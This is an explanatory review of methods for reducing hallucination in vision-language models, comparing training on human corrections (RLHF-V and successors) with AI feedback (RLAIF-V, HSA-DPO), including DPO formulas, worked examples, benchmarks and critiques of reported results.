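# Human corrections and AI feedback for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

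## Hallucination in vision-language models and how preference training reduces it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A hallucination is a statement in its answer that the image does not support. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows two cups to the left of a sink on a white counter, and no toaster. A model asked to describe the photograph answers, "Three cups stand to the right of the sink, next to a toaster. The counter is white." The number of cups, their position and the toaster are all hallucinations. Many kitchens have a toaster, so a reader who cannot see the photograph has no reason to doubt that this one does.

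Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce hallucination in vision-language models with two kinds of training labels, human corrections and AI feedback. In a human correction, a person rewrites only the wrong words in a model's answer. AI feedback consists of labels, scores or rewrites produced by another model or by the model itself. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on human corrections. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, replaced the human labelers with an open model. This avoids laborious human labeling, but the labeling model may make the same errors as the model being trained.

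Researchers sort hallucinations by what the wrong words describe. The toaster is an object error, "three" is a number error and "to the right of" is a position error. The model could also have got an attribute wrong (a black counter), a relation (a cup on a saucer when the cup is beside it), an action (a man washing cups when he is just standing there) or the text in the image (a misread brand name). These categories overlap, since a position is one kind of relation.

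The mix of error types depends on the model and the picture. Of the segments that people corrected for *RLHF-V*, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 62% object errors, 20% attribute errors and 15% relation errors, but some of its questions deliberately asked about absent things, which raises the share of object errors. In *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people corrected long descriptions by Google's Gemini-3-Pro. Spatial errors were the most common type for film stills and posters, and misread text was the most common for charts and screenshots.

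Labelers need rules for borderline cases. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, told their annotators to judge whether an answer is correct, not whether it is complete, so leaving out the white counter does not count as a hallucination. A factual claim that nobody could verify from the image does count, but a hedge such as "it looks like" does not. Annotators still often disagreed over whether the model had invented something or misdescribed something in the image. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, define hallucination more broadly, also including invented world knowledge and the failure to refuse a question that has no answer.

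### Forms of feedback

The kitchen description is answer A. Answer B is "Two cups stand to the left of the sink. The counter is black." A labeler, the person or model that judges the answers used for training, can respond to them in at least four ways.

| Form of feedback | What the labeler returns |
|---|---|
| Ranking of whole answers | B is better than A |
| Score per sentence | A, first sentence: wrong; A, second sentence: right |
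| Marked span | In A, "Three", "right" and "next to a toaster" are wrong |
| Corrected span | In A, "Three" becomes "Two", "right" becomes "left", and "next to a toaster" goes |

The ranking carries the least information. B has fewer errors but wrongly describes the counter as black, and training on the ranking rewards that error along with everything else in B. *RLHF-V* (Yu et al.) adds that people often disagree about which of two long answers is better when each has merits and flaws. It also points out that two separately written answers differ in wording as well as accuracy, so a model may learn a habit of phrasing instead of accuracy. A sentence score narrows down where the errors are, though here a single "wrong" covers three mistakes. The marked span locates each mistake, and the corrected span also supplies the right text. Writing the correction takes more work, because the labeler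 must count the cups rather than just suspect that the number is wrong.

Both people and models have supplied each of these forms of feedback. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists examples for most of them. One early project trained on 10,000 human preference labels, while another had OpenAI's GPT-4V evaluate answers from 12 models. People have labeled sentences and clauses, and in *RLAIF-V* a model scores each claim, or single checkable statement, in an answer. GPT-4V has also rewritten flawed answers, much as people do when they correct them.

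People and models also both mark hallucinated spans, at least in work on detecting hallucinations. Mickus and colleagues had three people mark each answer independently. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) prompts a model to return the answer unaltered, with tags around each unsupported span and an estimate of how likely three human annotators would be to agree. To judge whole answers, *SAGE* (2026) uses Gemini-3-Pro with a prompt that lists absent objects and incorrect counts, attributes, spatial relationships and actions as hallucinations.

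*RLHF-V* used spans corrected by people, while *RLAIF-V* used a model's scores for each claim. Because the labels differed in both source and form, either could explain a difference between the two papers' results.

### Preference pairs and DPO

Feedback in any form usually becomes preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better. A ranking of two answers is already a pair. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues turn scores into pairs by counting the claims that the labeler rejects in each answer and preferring the answer with fewer. A correction also creates a pair, with the corrected text preferred over the original. A marked span alone is not enough to make a pair, because the labeler has not said what a better answer would be.

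The older way to use such pairs begins with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the vision-language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It rests on the observation that the reward of an answer can take the form of a ratio between two models' probabilities:

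$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ depends on the image and prompt but not on the answer. It is therefore the same for both answers in a pair, and it disappears when one subtracts the worse answer's reward from the better one's. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

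$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the input, that is, the image together with the prompt.
- $y_w$ is the better answer of the pair and $y_l$ the worse one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model, the one whose hallucinations the training is meant to reduce, gives to answer $y$.
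- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the trained model from before training.
- $\rho(y)$ is the log-ratio of answer $y$. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the trained model may move from the reference. *RLHF-V* used 0.5.
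- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the training data.

In the kitchen example, $y_l$ is the original description and $y_w$ is the corrected version. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so realistic values are well below zero. If the reference model assigns −24 to the corrected answer and −20 to the original, it is more likely to produce its own mistake than the correction. Before training, the trained model assigns the same log-probabilities as the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

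After some training, the log-probability of the corrected answer has risen to −22 and that of the original has fallen to −23. The log-ratios are now +2 and −3, and their difference of 5, multiplied by β = 0.5, gives 2.5. Since σ(2.5) is about 0.924, the loss has dropped to 0.079. The slope of the loss with respect to either log-probability has size β(1 − σ), which has fallen from 0.25 at the start to 0.038, so the model now changes very little when trained on a pair it has already learned.

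The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when the true description becomes less likely. If the corrected answer had fallen from −24 to −27 while the original fell from −20 to −28, the difference would again be 5 and the loss again 0.079. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, one variant of DPO adds an anchoring term to prevent this. The formula also doesn't account for the labeler's identity or reliability. If a labeler marks the toaster answer as the better one, training with this loss makes the toaster more likely.

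### Rates and tests

Two hallucination rates recur in the experiments. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination. The mention-level rate is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports these rates for objects in captions as CHAIR<sub>S</sub> and CHAIR<sub>I</sub>. Suppose a model describes four photographs, naming three objects in each, and the only object it invents is a toaster. The response-level rate is 1 in 4, or 25%, and the mention-level rate is 1 in 12, or about 8%.

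Longer answers have more chances to include an error, which inflates the share of answers with at least one hallucination. Human annotators working for Li and colleagues found a hallucination in 80% of the short descriptions by InternVL3-8B, a small open model, but in only 15% of the sentences. When the mention-level rate relies on a list of objects, it misses errors such as wrong counts and positions. Li and colleagues compared such a rate with the number of hallucinations that people had marked, using 50 images for each of four models. The correlations ranged from −0.32 to +0.04, so the object-based rate was nearly useless for estimating the total number of errors in an answer.

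Four tests supply most of the results in the training experiments.

**Object HalBench** tests models on detailed descriptions of 300 photographs from COCO, an image collection with exhaustive object labels. ChatGPT extracts the objects mentioned in each description, and comparing them with the labels gives both rates.

**MHumanEval** has 146 items, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench, and covers long descriptions and short questions. People judge the answers to measure the percentage of responses that contain any type of hallucination.

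MMHal-Bench pairs 96 images with newly written questions. In the benchmark's standard form, GPT-4 scores each model's answer by comparing it with a human answer and a few object labels.

AMBER has more than 15,000 samples, and the experiments mostly use its yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations. Answers are scored against fixed annotations, using accuracy and F1 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) rather than a hallucination rate.

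Results on the same test are not always comparable. Yu and colleagues in *RLHF-V* concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the labels it relied on were incomplete. They used human judges instead and reported hallucinations in 52.1% of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers. *RLAIF-V* returned to GPT-4 as the judge and reported 38.5% for the same model. Separate runs of the model may explain some of that gap but are unlikely to explain all of it. MHumanEval avoids this problem but has only 146 items, so a rate near 50% has a sampling margin of about eight points either way. *FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of current models on AMBER as nearly saturated.

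### How common hallucination is in 2026

The most useful recent measurement comes from an April 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, in which annotators corrected 1,000 image descriptions written by Gemini-3-Pro. They found hallucinations in 63% of the descriptions, with about 1.7 errors in each text of roughly 200 words. The share of descriptions with hallucinations was 26% for nature photographs, 41% for charts, 68% for screenshots, 88% for film stills and 90% for posters. The team had chosen images that tend to provoke hallucinations, so a random set of photographs would give lower figures.

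Invented objects are a shrinking part of the problem. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which counts only this kind of error, finds very few in descriptions by recent models. Models have more trouble with finer details. Yin and colleagues edited realistic images so that one detail defied common sense, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom. The best models of 2025 answered about 45% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.7% for untrained students. On counting, GPT-4.1 scored 19.5% and the students 88.7%. Because the images were designed to mislead, these results measure how readily a model falls back on what is usual, not how often it errs in ordinary use.

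Newer models do not always hallucinate less. Zhou and colleagues measured higher hallucination rates for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.0 and 5.1. On object questions, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated in 25.9% of cases, compared with 23.9% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Evidence from daily life is scarcer. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o, now an old model. The app's first descriptions had a mean accuracy of 2.9 out of 3. But 22.2% of its answers to users' requests were incorrect, and 34.6% of its answers to follow-up questions about text and graphics contained a hallucination. Some of those errors concerned medication doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

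## Training experiments with human corrections

The main experiment with human corrections is *RLHF-V*, which Yu and colleagues published in December 2023. They worked with Muffin, an open model built around a 13-billion-parameter language model, and collected its answers to about 1,400 prompts. Some prompts came from an existing set of training conversations, and GPT-4 wrote others asking for image descriptions. People then rewrote the wrong parts of each answer. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, so a typical preference pair is two short paragraphs that differ in two or three places.

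Yu and colleagues put their objection to rankings into a formula, which splits the difference between the better and the worse answer of a pair into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

- $Y_p$ is what people truly prefer, such as the right number of cups.
- $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, a feature that tends to accompany the better answers although nobody prefers it for its own sake. If the better answers in a dataset often contain the word "appears", a model can learn to write "appears".
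- $Y_n$ is wording noise, such as "two cups stand by the sink" in one answer and "there are two cups by the sink" in the other.

Only the first part is worth learning. The shallow bias misleads the model, while wording noise makes the real difference harder to find, so the model needs more pairs. When people rank two separately written answers, all three parts are mixed together. A correction leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, which removes nearly all of the wording noise.

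Yu and colleagues write that corrections also exclude the shallow bias. That claim seems a little too strong. Deleting a mention of a toaster makes an answer shorter. If many corrections are deletions, the better answer in a pair will usually be the shorter one, and a model could learn from this to give shorter answers.

### Giving the corrected words more weight

Plain DPO weights every token equally, although most tokens in a corrected answer are identical to those in the original. Tokens before the first correction have the same context in both answers, so the model gives them equal probabilities and they cancel when DPO compares the answers. After the first correction, the contexts differ. For example, "cups" follows "Two" in one answer and "Three" in the other, so training can widen the gap between the answers partly by changing the probability of "cups", even though nobody corrected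 that word.

Yu and colleagues therefore divide the tokens into unchanged ones, $y_u$, and corrected ones, $y_c$, and multiply the second group by a weight $\gamma$:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. Dividing by $N$ keeps the length of an answer from driving its score. The weighted score then takes the place of the ordinary log-probability everywhere in the DPO loss. (The 2025 alignment survey by Yu and colleagues, a different team, prints the loss with $\gamma$ on the unchanged tokens, which would have the opposite effect.)

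If each word and the full stop is one token, the corrected sentence "Two cups stand to the left of the sink." has 10 tokens, of which "Two" and "left" are corrections. In plain DPO, these two make up 2/10 of the sum. With the weighting, $N$ is 8 + 5 × 2 = 18, and they account for 10/18 of the weight, or about 56%.

Dividing by $N$ also turns a sum into an average, which changes how training proceeds. With β = 0.5, the slope with respect to the log-probability of each corrected token starts at 0.25 for the plain loss and 0.07 for the weighted loss. If training then raises the log-probability of both correct words by 1 and lowers that of both wrong words by 1, the slopes drop to 0.06 and 0.05, respectively. Because the weighted loss starts with a smaller slope that shrinks more slowly, comparing the two losses at the same β does not isolate the effect of the extra weight on corrected words.

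### How much the corrections helped

For the full training recipe, Yu and colleagues also tuned the model on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with answers written by people. They stopped cropping training images at random, because a crop can cut out an object that the accompanying text mentions, and the model then learns to describe things it can't see. The table gives the percentage of the 146 MHumanEval answers that contained each kind of error.

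| Version of the model | Object | Position | Number | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 tuning only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Full recipe with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Full recipe with weighted DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

The paper's abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate, which is the relative fall in object errors, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of answers with any error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative drop of 26%.

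Corrections account for about half of that fall. Tuning on VQAv2 alone had already lowered the rate to 65.1%, accounting for 9.6 of the 19.2 points. The split varies widely by type of error. VQAv2 tuning did not reduce object or position errors, so the improvement there came after the model saw corrections. But it accounted for 8.9 of the 11.6 points for numbers, which is plausible because VQAv2 includes counting questions. VQAv2 is also human work, but of a much older and more common kind than correcting a model's mistakes.

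The sample is small, so the 9.6-point gap between VQAv2 tuning and the full recipe amounts to 14 answers, which is suggestive but not firm. The fall in object errors, from 50 answers to 32, is better evidence. The evidence for the weighted loss is much weaker, because it beat plain DPO by three answers overall and did four answers worse on numbers. Putting random cropping back raised the overall rate to 59.6%, so this image-processing step made at least as much difference as the new loss.

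The improvement was far larger on Object HalBench, which counts only invented objects in long descriptions, the type of error that corrections helped with most. The response-level hallucination rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly better than GPT-4V, and the mention-level rate fell from 24.5% to 7.5%, about equal to GPT-4V. On MHumanEval, the corrected model and GPT-4V also had similar rates of object errors, but GPT-4V made some kind of error in 45.9% of its answers, about ten percentage points less than the corrected model.

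The evidence is mixed on whether the model just became more cautious. On LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 grades general helpfulness, the conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. These results are more fairly described as a modest loss of detail than as comparable to the base model's, which is how Yu and colleagues describe them. Such a loss would be expected if the model had learned to leave things out.

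Yu and colleagues also tested whether a familiar scene makes the model more likely to hallucinate objects that usually belong there, such as a toaster in a kitchen. For ten common kitchen objects, the corrected model's hallucination rate was 3.8% across all images and 5.9% in kitchens, compared with 18.9% and 23.9% for LLaVA-1.5, another open model of the time. Averaged over kitchens, living rooms, bathrooms and streets, the increase was 1.7 points for the corrected model, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. They take the small increase as a sign that corrections teach a model the limits of reasonable guessing. In relative terms, though, the corrected model's rate for kitchen objects rose by more than half in kitchens, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by only about a quarter. The comparison also leaves out Muffin, so it doesn't show how much the training changed the effect.

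In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues compared training on their human corrections with training on 2,200 human rankings from an earlier project, LLaVA-RLHF. They found that about 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate as much as all the rankings did. The rate kept falling as they added corrections, and they expected it to fall further with more than 1,400.

Part of that advantage may come from the source of the answers rather than the form of the labels. People had corrected Muffin's own answers, and such text is on-policy, meaning that Muffin would produce it with appreciable probability. The rankings compared answers sampled from a version of LLaVA, and Muffin may have been unlikely to write either answer in a pair. Because the experiment changed both the form of the labels and the source of the answers, the elevenfold difference is not a reliable estimate of how many rankings one correction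 can replace. The same corrections also reduced hallucination in LLaVA, though by much less.

### Marking errors without correcting them

In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, which appeared four months before *RLHF-V*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) had annotators mark errors without correcting them. The open model InstructBLIP first described each of 4,000 COCO photographs four times. Ten annotators, who had to pass a training course with at least 85% accuracy, then labeled segments of the 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. "Analysis" covers interpretation, such as a remark that a street has a lively atmosphere. The resulting dataset, M-HalDetect, has more than ten times as many answers as the *RLHF-V* dataset.

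Since marked spans don't form pairs, Gunjal and colleagues adapted DPO to single segments:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta k)\right], \qquad k = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the segment is accurate} \\ -r & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}, \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $y$ is one segment and $x$ is everything before it, including the image. Training makes accurate segments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely. The loss omits the $Z(x)$ term, even though that term cancels only between two paired answers and this formula has no pairs.

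In practice, lowering the probability of "next to a toaster" doesn't train the model on what to write instead, and some of the probability could go to "next to a kettle". Yu and colleagues raise this objection in *RLHF-V* to argue for full corrections.

Training on marked spans still worked fairly well. People judged new descriptions of 50 images and found that the truthful share of the factual content had risen from 71% to 83%. In a second approach, Gunjal and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, had InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of each image and kept the one with the best score. The truthful share reached 87%, but InstructBLIP had to write 64 descriptions for each one used. The reward model also worked on mPLUG-Owl, whose text the annotators had never seen. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised its truthful share from 48% to 71%.

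Negative labels can backfire, as one variant showed. When Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as undesirable along with the inaccurate segments, the truthful share was 70%, no better than before training. They suspect this happened because InstructBLIP tends to end with a sentence of interpretation. Training that makes this sentence less likely would also delay the ending, so the model would keep describing the image after it had run out of accurate things to say.

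These percentages are based on words, while MHumanEval counts answers, so comparing them can't show whether marking or correcting works better. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that their trained model's descriptions had become slightly more generic, a familiar side effect.

### Ranking whole answers

Yu and colleagues borrowed the rankings from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers and chose from each pair the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if neither had any, the more helpful one.

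One of the worked examples for the crowdworkers has the same weakness as the ranking of the two kitchen descriptions. The preferred description of a busy street includes a man with an umbrella who isn't in the image, and it is preferred because the other description has more errors. In another example, about a sleeping cat, the first answer is labeled as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation, the first contains an error and the second is factual. If the crowdworkers saw this example as printed, they learned the task partly from a mislabeled pair.

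Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on the rankings and then used reinforcement learning to make their model, LLaVA-RLHF, score well on it. This raised the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version's score on a general conversation test from 86.3 to 93.4, but its average rating on MMHal-Bench stayed at 1.8. The model had learned to give longer answers because the reward model scored them higher whether or not they were accurate, which is an example of the shallow bias $Y_s$.

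To address this, they gave the reward model extra facts about each image, such as five human-written captions, so that it could recognize claims the captions did not support. They also penalized longer answers. The MMHal-Bench rating then rose to 2.1, but the share of answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 55% to 57% in the 13-billion-parameter one, a change of one or two answers out of 96.

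Before training the larger model on rankings, Sun and colleagues tuned it on question sets and captions made by people, including VQAv2, and its hallucination rate dropped from 84% to 55%. Some of that drop is artificial, because they had picked the MMHal-Bench questions to make the original model fail. Even so, VQAv2 appears to have been an inexpensive source of much of the improvement in both projects.

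A natural response is that 10,000 rankings were too few, or that crowdworkers were not careful enough. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, tested a much bigger and more careful version. Annotators evaluated answers to about 30,000 questions, supervised by eight researchers, and their rankings yielded more than 120,000 pairs. When every answer to a question was poor, an annotator wrote a correct one. When all were equally good, an annotator inserted deliberate errors to make a worse one. Zhang and colleagues trained with a version of DPO that adjusts β for each pair, using a larger value when a reward model sees a bigger difference in quality. These are the results for LLaVA-OV-7B, an open model from 2024:

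| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 38.54% | 38.54% |
| MMHal-Bench, average rating | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| Object hallucination, response-level rate | 44.0% | 41.67% |
| Object hallucination, mention-level rate | 8.52% | 7.69% |
| WildVision, win rate in conversation | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe responses, average over several tests | 40.2% | 13.9% |

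The model became much better at conversation and much safer, but it hallucinated about as often as before. If the object test used the usual 300 photographs, the response-level improvement means that seven fewer descriptions contained hallucinated objects. Two smaller models in the same study also changed little on MMHal-Bench, one going from 55.2% to 55.4% and the other from 49.0% to 46.3%.

The most likely reason is that the annotators ranked answers on more than faithfulness to the image. They scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, then gave an overall ranking based on all three. An answer with one invented detail can rank first if it is more helpful than the others, and training then rewards the invented detail as well as the helpfulness. The large gains in conversation and safety suggest that the rankings mostly reflected helpfulness and ethics, and that the model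 learned these preferences.

The questions also covered a broad range of tasks. Only 9,575 asked for a long answer about an image, the kind of answer in which models tend to invent objects. The rest were short questions, multiple-choice questions, safety tests and questions about videos.

A third possible reason is that the ranked answers came from other, mostly far stronger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. A model of 7 billion parameters makes different mistakes, so training it against errors it would rarely make doesn't reduce its own. *RLHF-V* avoided this problem by correcting the trained model's own answers. One result in *MM-RLHF* is evidence against this explanation. When LLaVA-OV-7B wrote eight answers to each question itself and reward models ranked them, the overall results were worse than with human rankings of other models' answers.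 But this experiment changed both the source of the answers and the labeler, and it measured general ability more than hallucination.

The average MMHal-Bench rating rewards informative answers as well as accurate ones, so it can rise while the number of flawed answers stays at 37 out of 96. The same thing had happened with LLaVA-RLHF. Reporting only the rating can therefore make a model seem to hallucinate less when it has mainly become more informative.

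### Corrections on newer models

*RLHF-V* has few direct successors. People still mark hallucinated spans, but often to build tests rather than to train models. For one benchmark, Mickus and colleagues told annotators to highlight the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make an answer correct. *RLHF-V* annotators made nearly the same judgment, but they also wrote replacement text.

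Other recent projects also use corrected answers, but a model does some or all of the writing. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people critique a video caption, and a model uses the critique to write a better one. The critique has to be accurate and complete, or the new caption will still be wrong. The project trains models on the improved captions. Training them to write critiques and recognize good captions as well improved the results. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses no human corrections. The model being trained checks its own answer, rewrites the errors in its own style, and then adds details it had missed, with instructions not to mention the objects it has just rejected. Keeping the model's own style, like correcting only the wrong words, limits differences in wording that have nothing to do with the errors.

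In the closest recent counterpart, *EditCaption*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, to compare an image before and after an edit and write the instruction that would produce the change. Models often confuse left with right, misdescribe a change of viewpoint or leave out details.

Training had two stages. The models first learned from 100,000 instructions that another model had drafted and people had refined. Wang and colleagues then collected new instructions from the trained model, selected 10,000 that still contained these faults, and had people correct them. Each pair contained a corrected instruction and the model's original, which was the rejected text. As in *RLHF-V*, the rejected text was therefore typical of what the model produces, but the annotators could change more than the wrong words.

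The annotators also recorded the type and severity of each error, and the loss makes use of both. It subtracts a margin $m$ from the usual DPO gap, so that the model has to separate the two answers further before it stops learning from them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta - m)\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is everything inside $\sigma$ in the ordinary DPO loss. In the kitchen example, $\Delta$ reached 2.5, which gives a loss of 0.079. With a margin of 1, the loss would be 0.201, and the pair would continue to influence training. The margin is larger for severe errors, for reversed directions and for pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to its own mistake than to the correction. This method gives extra weight to certain pairs, rather than to certain words within a pair as *RLHF-V* does.

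Human judges examined instructions for 400 image pairs. Before training, 47.75% of the larger model's instructions had a critical error, meaning one that made the instruction unusable. This share fell to 23.0% with plain DPO and 17.5% with the margin. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 51.5% to 29.0% and 23.75%, respectively. Gemini-3-Pro made critical errors in 21.0% of its instructions. These figures include the effect of the first training stage, so they don't isolate what the 10,000 corrected pairs added. Critical errors also include omissions, which are not hallucinations. Still, the experiment shows that human-refined text can greatly improve a strong 2026 model on a task where models make systematic mistakes. It is weaker evidence about ordinary image descriptions, for which the best controlled evidence on human corrections is still the 146 answers in *RLHF-V*.

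## Training experiments with AI feedback

In December 2023, the same month as *RLHF-V*, another team published a dataset in which a model replaced the human annotators. Several other methods followed, differing mainly in how much the labeler judges at once, from a single yes-or-no question to a whole answer, and in whether a model also writes the better text.

### Checking one claim at a time

In *RLAIF-V* (May 2024), Yu and colleagues broke the labeler's job into questions simple enough for an open model:

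1. The trained model answers the same prompt several times. Only the random seed changes, so the answers share a style and differ mainly in content.
2. A language model splits each answer into claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question.
3. The labeler, an open vision-language model, receives the image and answers each question. It rejects a claim if "no" gets a higher probability than "yes".
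4. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the better one of a preference pair. Answers with equal counts do not form a pair, and each prompt supplies at most two pairs.
5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO. The cycle then starts again with new answers from the updated model.

They ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. New answers keep the pairs on-policy as training changes what the model writes.

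The two kitchen answers from earlier, A with the toaster and B with the black counter, would go through the labeler like this:

| Answer | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Are there three cups? | No |
| A | Are the cups to the right of the sink? | No |
| A | Is there a toaster next to the cups? | No |
| A | Is the counter white? | Yes |
| B | Are there two cups? | Yes |
| B | Are the cups to the left of the sink? | Yes |
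| B | Is the counter black? | No |

A has three rejected claims and B has one, so B is the better answer. As with a ranking of whole answers, training then rewards B's incorrect black counter and penalizes A's correct white one. A human correction would have fixed the color, whereas this method depends on other pairs to counteract the error. But the count tolerates some bad labels. Two wrong verdicts out of these seven could at worst produce a tie, which discards the pair, and it would take three to reverse the preference.

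Counting rejected claims also favors answers that make few claims, so "This is a kitchen" would score better than both A and B. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped pairs in which the better answer was too short, until the better and worse answers differed in length by less than a word on average.

LLaVA 1.5 7B was trained on labels from a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, while OmniLMM 12B was trained on labels it gave its own answers. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

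| Model | Object HalBench, response-level | Object HalBench, mention-level | MHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, before | 54.5 | 27.8 | 67.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, after | 10.5 | 5.2 | 44.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B, before | 19.4 | 10.9 | 52.7 |
| OmniLMM 12B, after | 4.5 | 2.9 | 35.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B (labeler) | 12.6 | 6.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 7.3 | 45.9 |

On MHumanEval, the improvements were 33 and 25 fewer flawed answers out of 146, large enough to take seriously despite the small sample. As with human corrections, invented objects fell much further than errors overall.

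LLaVA 1.5 ended up hallucinating less than the model that labeled its answers, and OmniLMM improved without a stronger vision-language model to learn from. This is probably because checking one specific claim is easier than writing a long description without mistakes. An ablation (a rerun with one component changed) supports this. When the labeler gave each answer a single overall score, the trained model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 53.1%, about the same as before training. With claim-by-claim verdicts, it was 20.6%. The labeler's ability still mattered, since the rate was 33.0% when the smaller OmniLMM was the labeler.

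A model trained this way can also rank its own answers, because the log-ratio in the DPO reward is higher for text that training has made more likely. Yu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from LLaVA 1.5 and 16 from OmniLMM, then kept the answer with the highest average log-ratio per token. The MHumanEval rates fell further, to 39.7% for LLaVA 1.5 and 29.5% for OmniLMM.

### Detecting errors and rewriting them

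*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents HSA-DPO, a method closer to human correction because a model also supplies the better text. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first labeled a modest number of answers sentence by sentence, recording each error's type (object, attribute or relationship), a severity from 1 to 3 and a reason. Xiao and colleagues then trained an open model on these labels to detect errors. This model flagged errors in new answers, and LLaVA-1.5-13B used the flags to rewrite those answers. Each rewritten answer formed a pair with its original.

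Some human work went into the labels. When GPT-4 judged image descriptions, it also received annotations from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people had recorded the objects, attributes and spatial relationships in each picture. The annotations were made for other purposes, but they gave GPT-4 a reference that isn't available for ordinary photographs.

The response-level rate on Object HalBench fell from 46.3% to 5.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 36.0% to 11.0% for Qwen-VL-Chat. On the descriptive part of AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 13.4%. (The paper's abstract gives relative reductions of 76.3% and 36.1% for LLaVA-1.5, but these results work out to 89% and 63%.)

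Most of the benefit depended on the detector. When LLaVA rewrote answers without the detector's flags, the trained model still hallucinated objects in 42.1% of its descriptions. LLaVA could evidently fix errors that were flagged, but it found few by itself. Training also did little to reduce errors about relations and actions. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of relationship errors in their training pairs. A model trained this way can't learn to avoid errors that the detector seldom flags.

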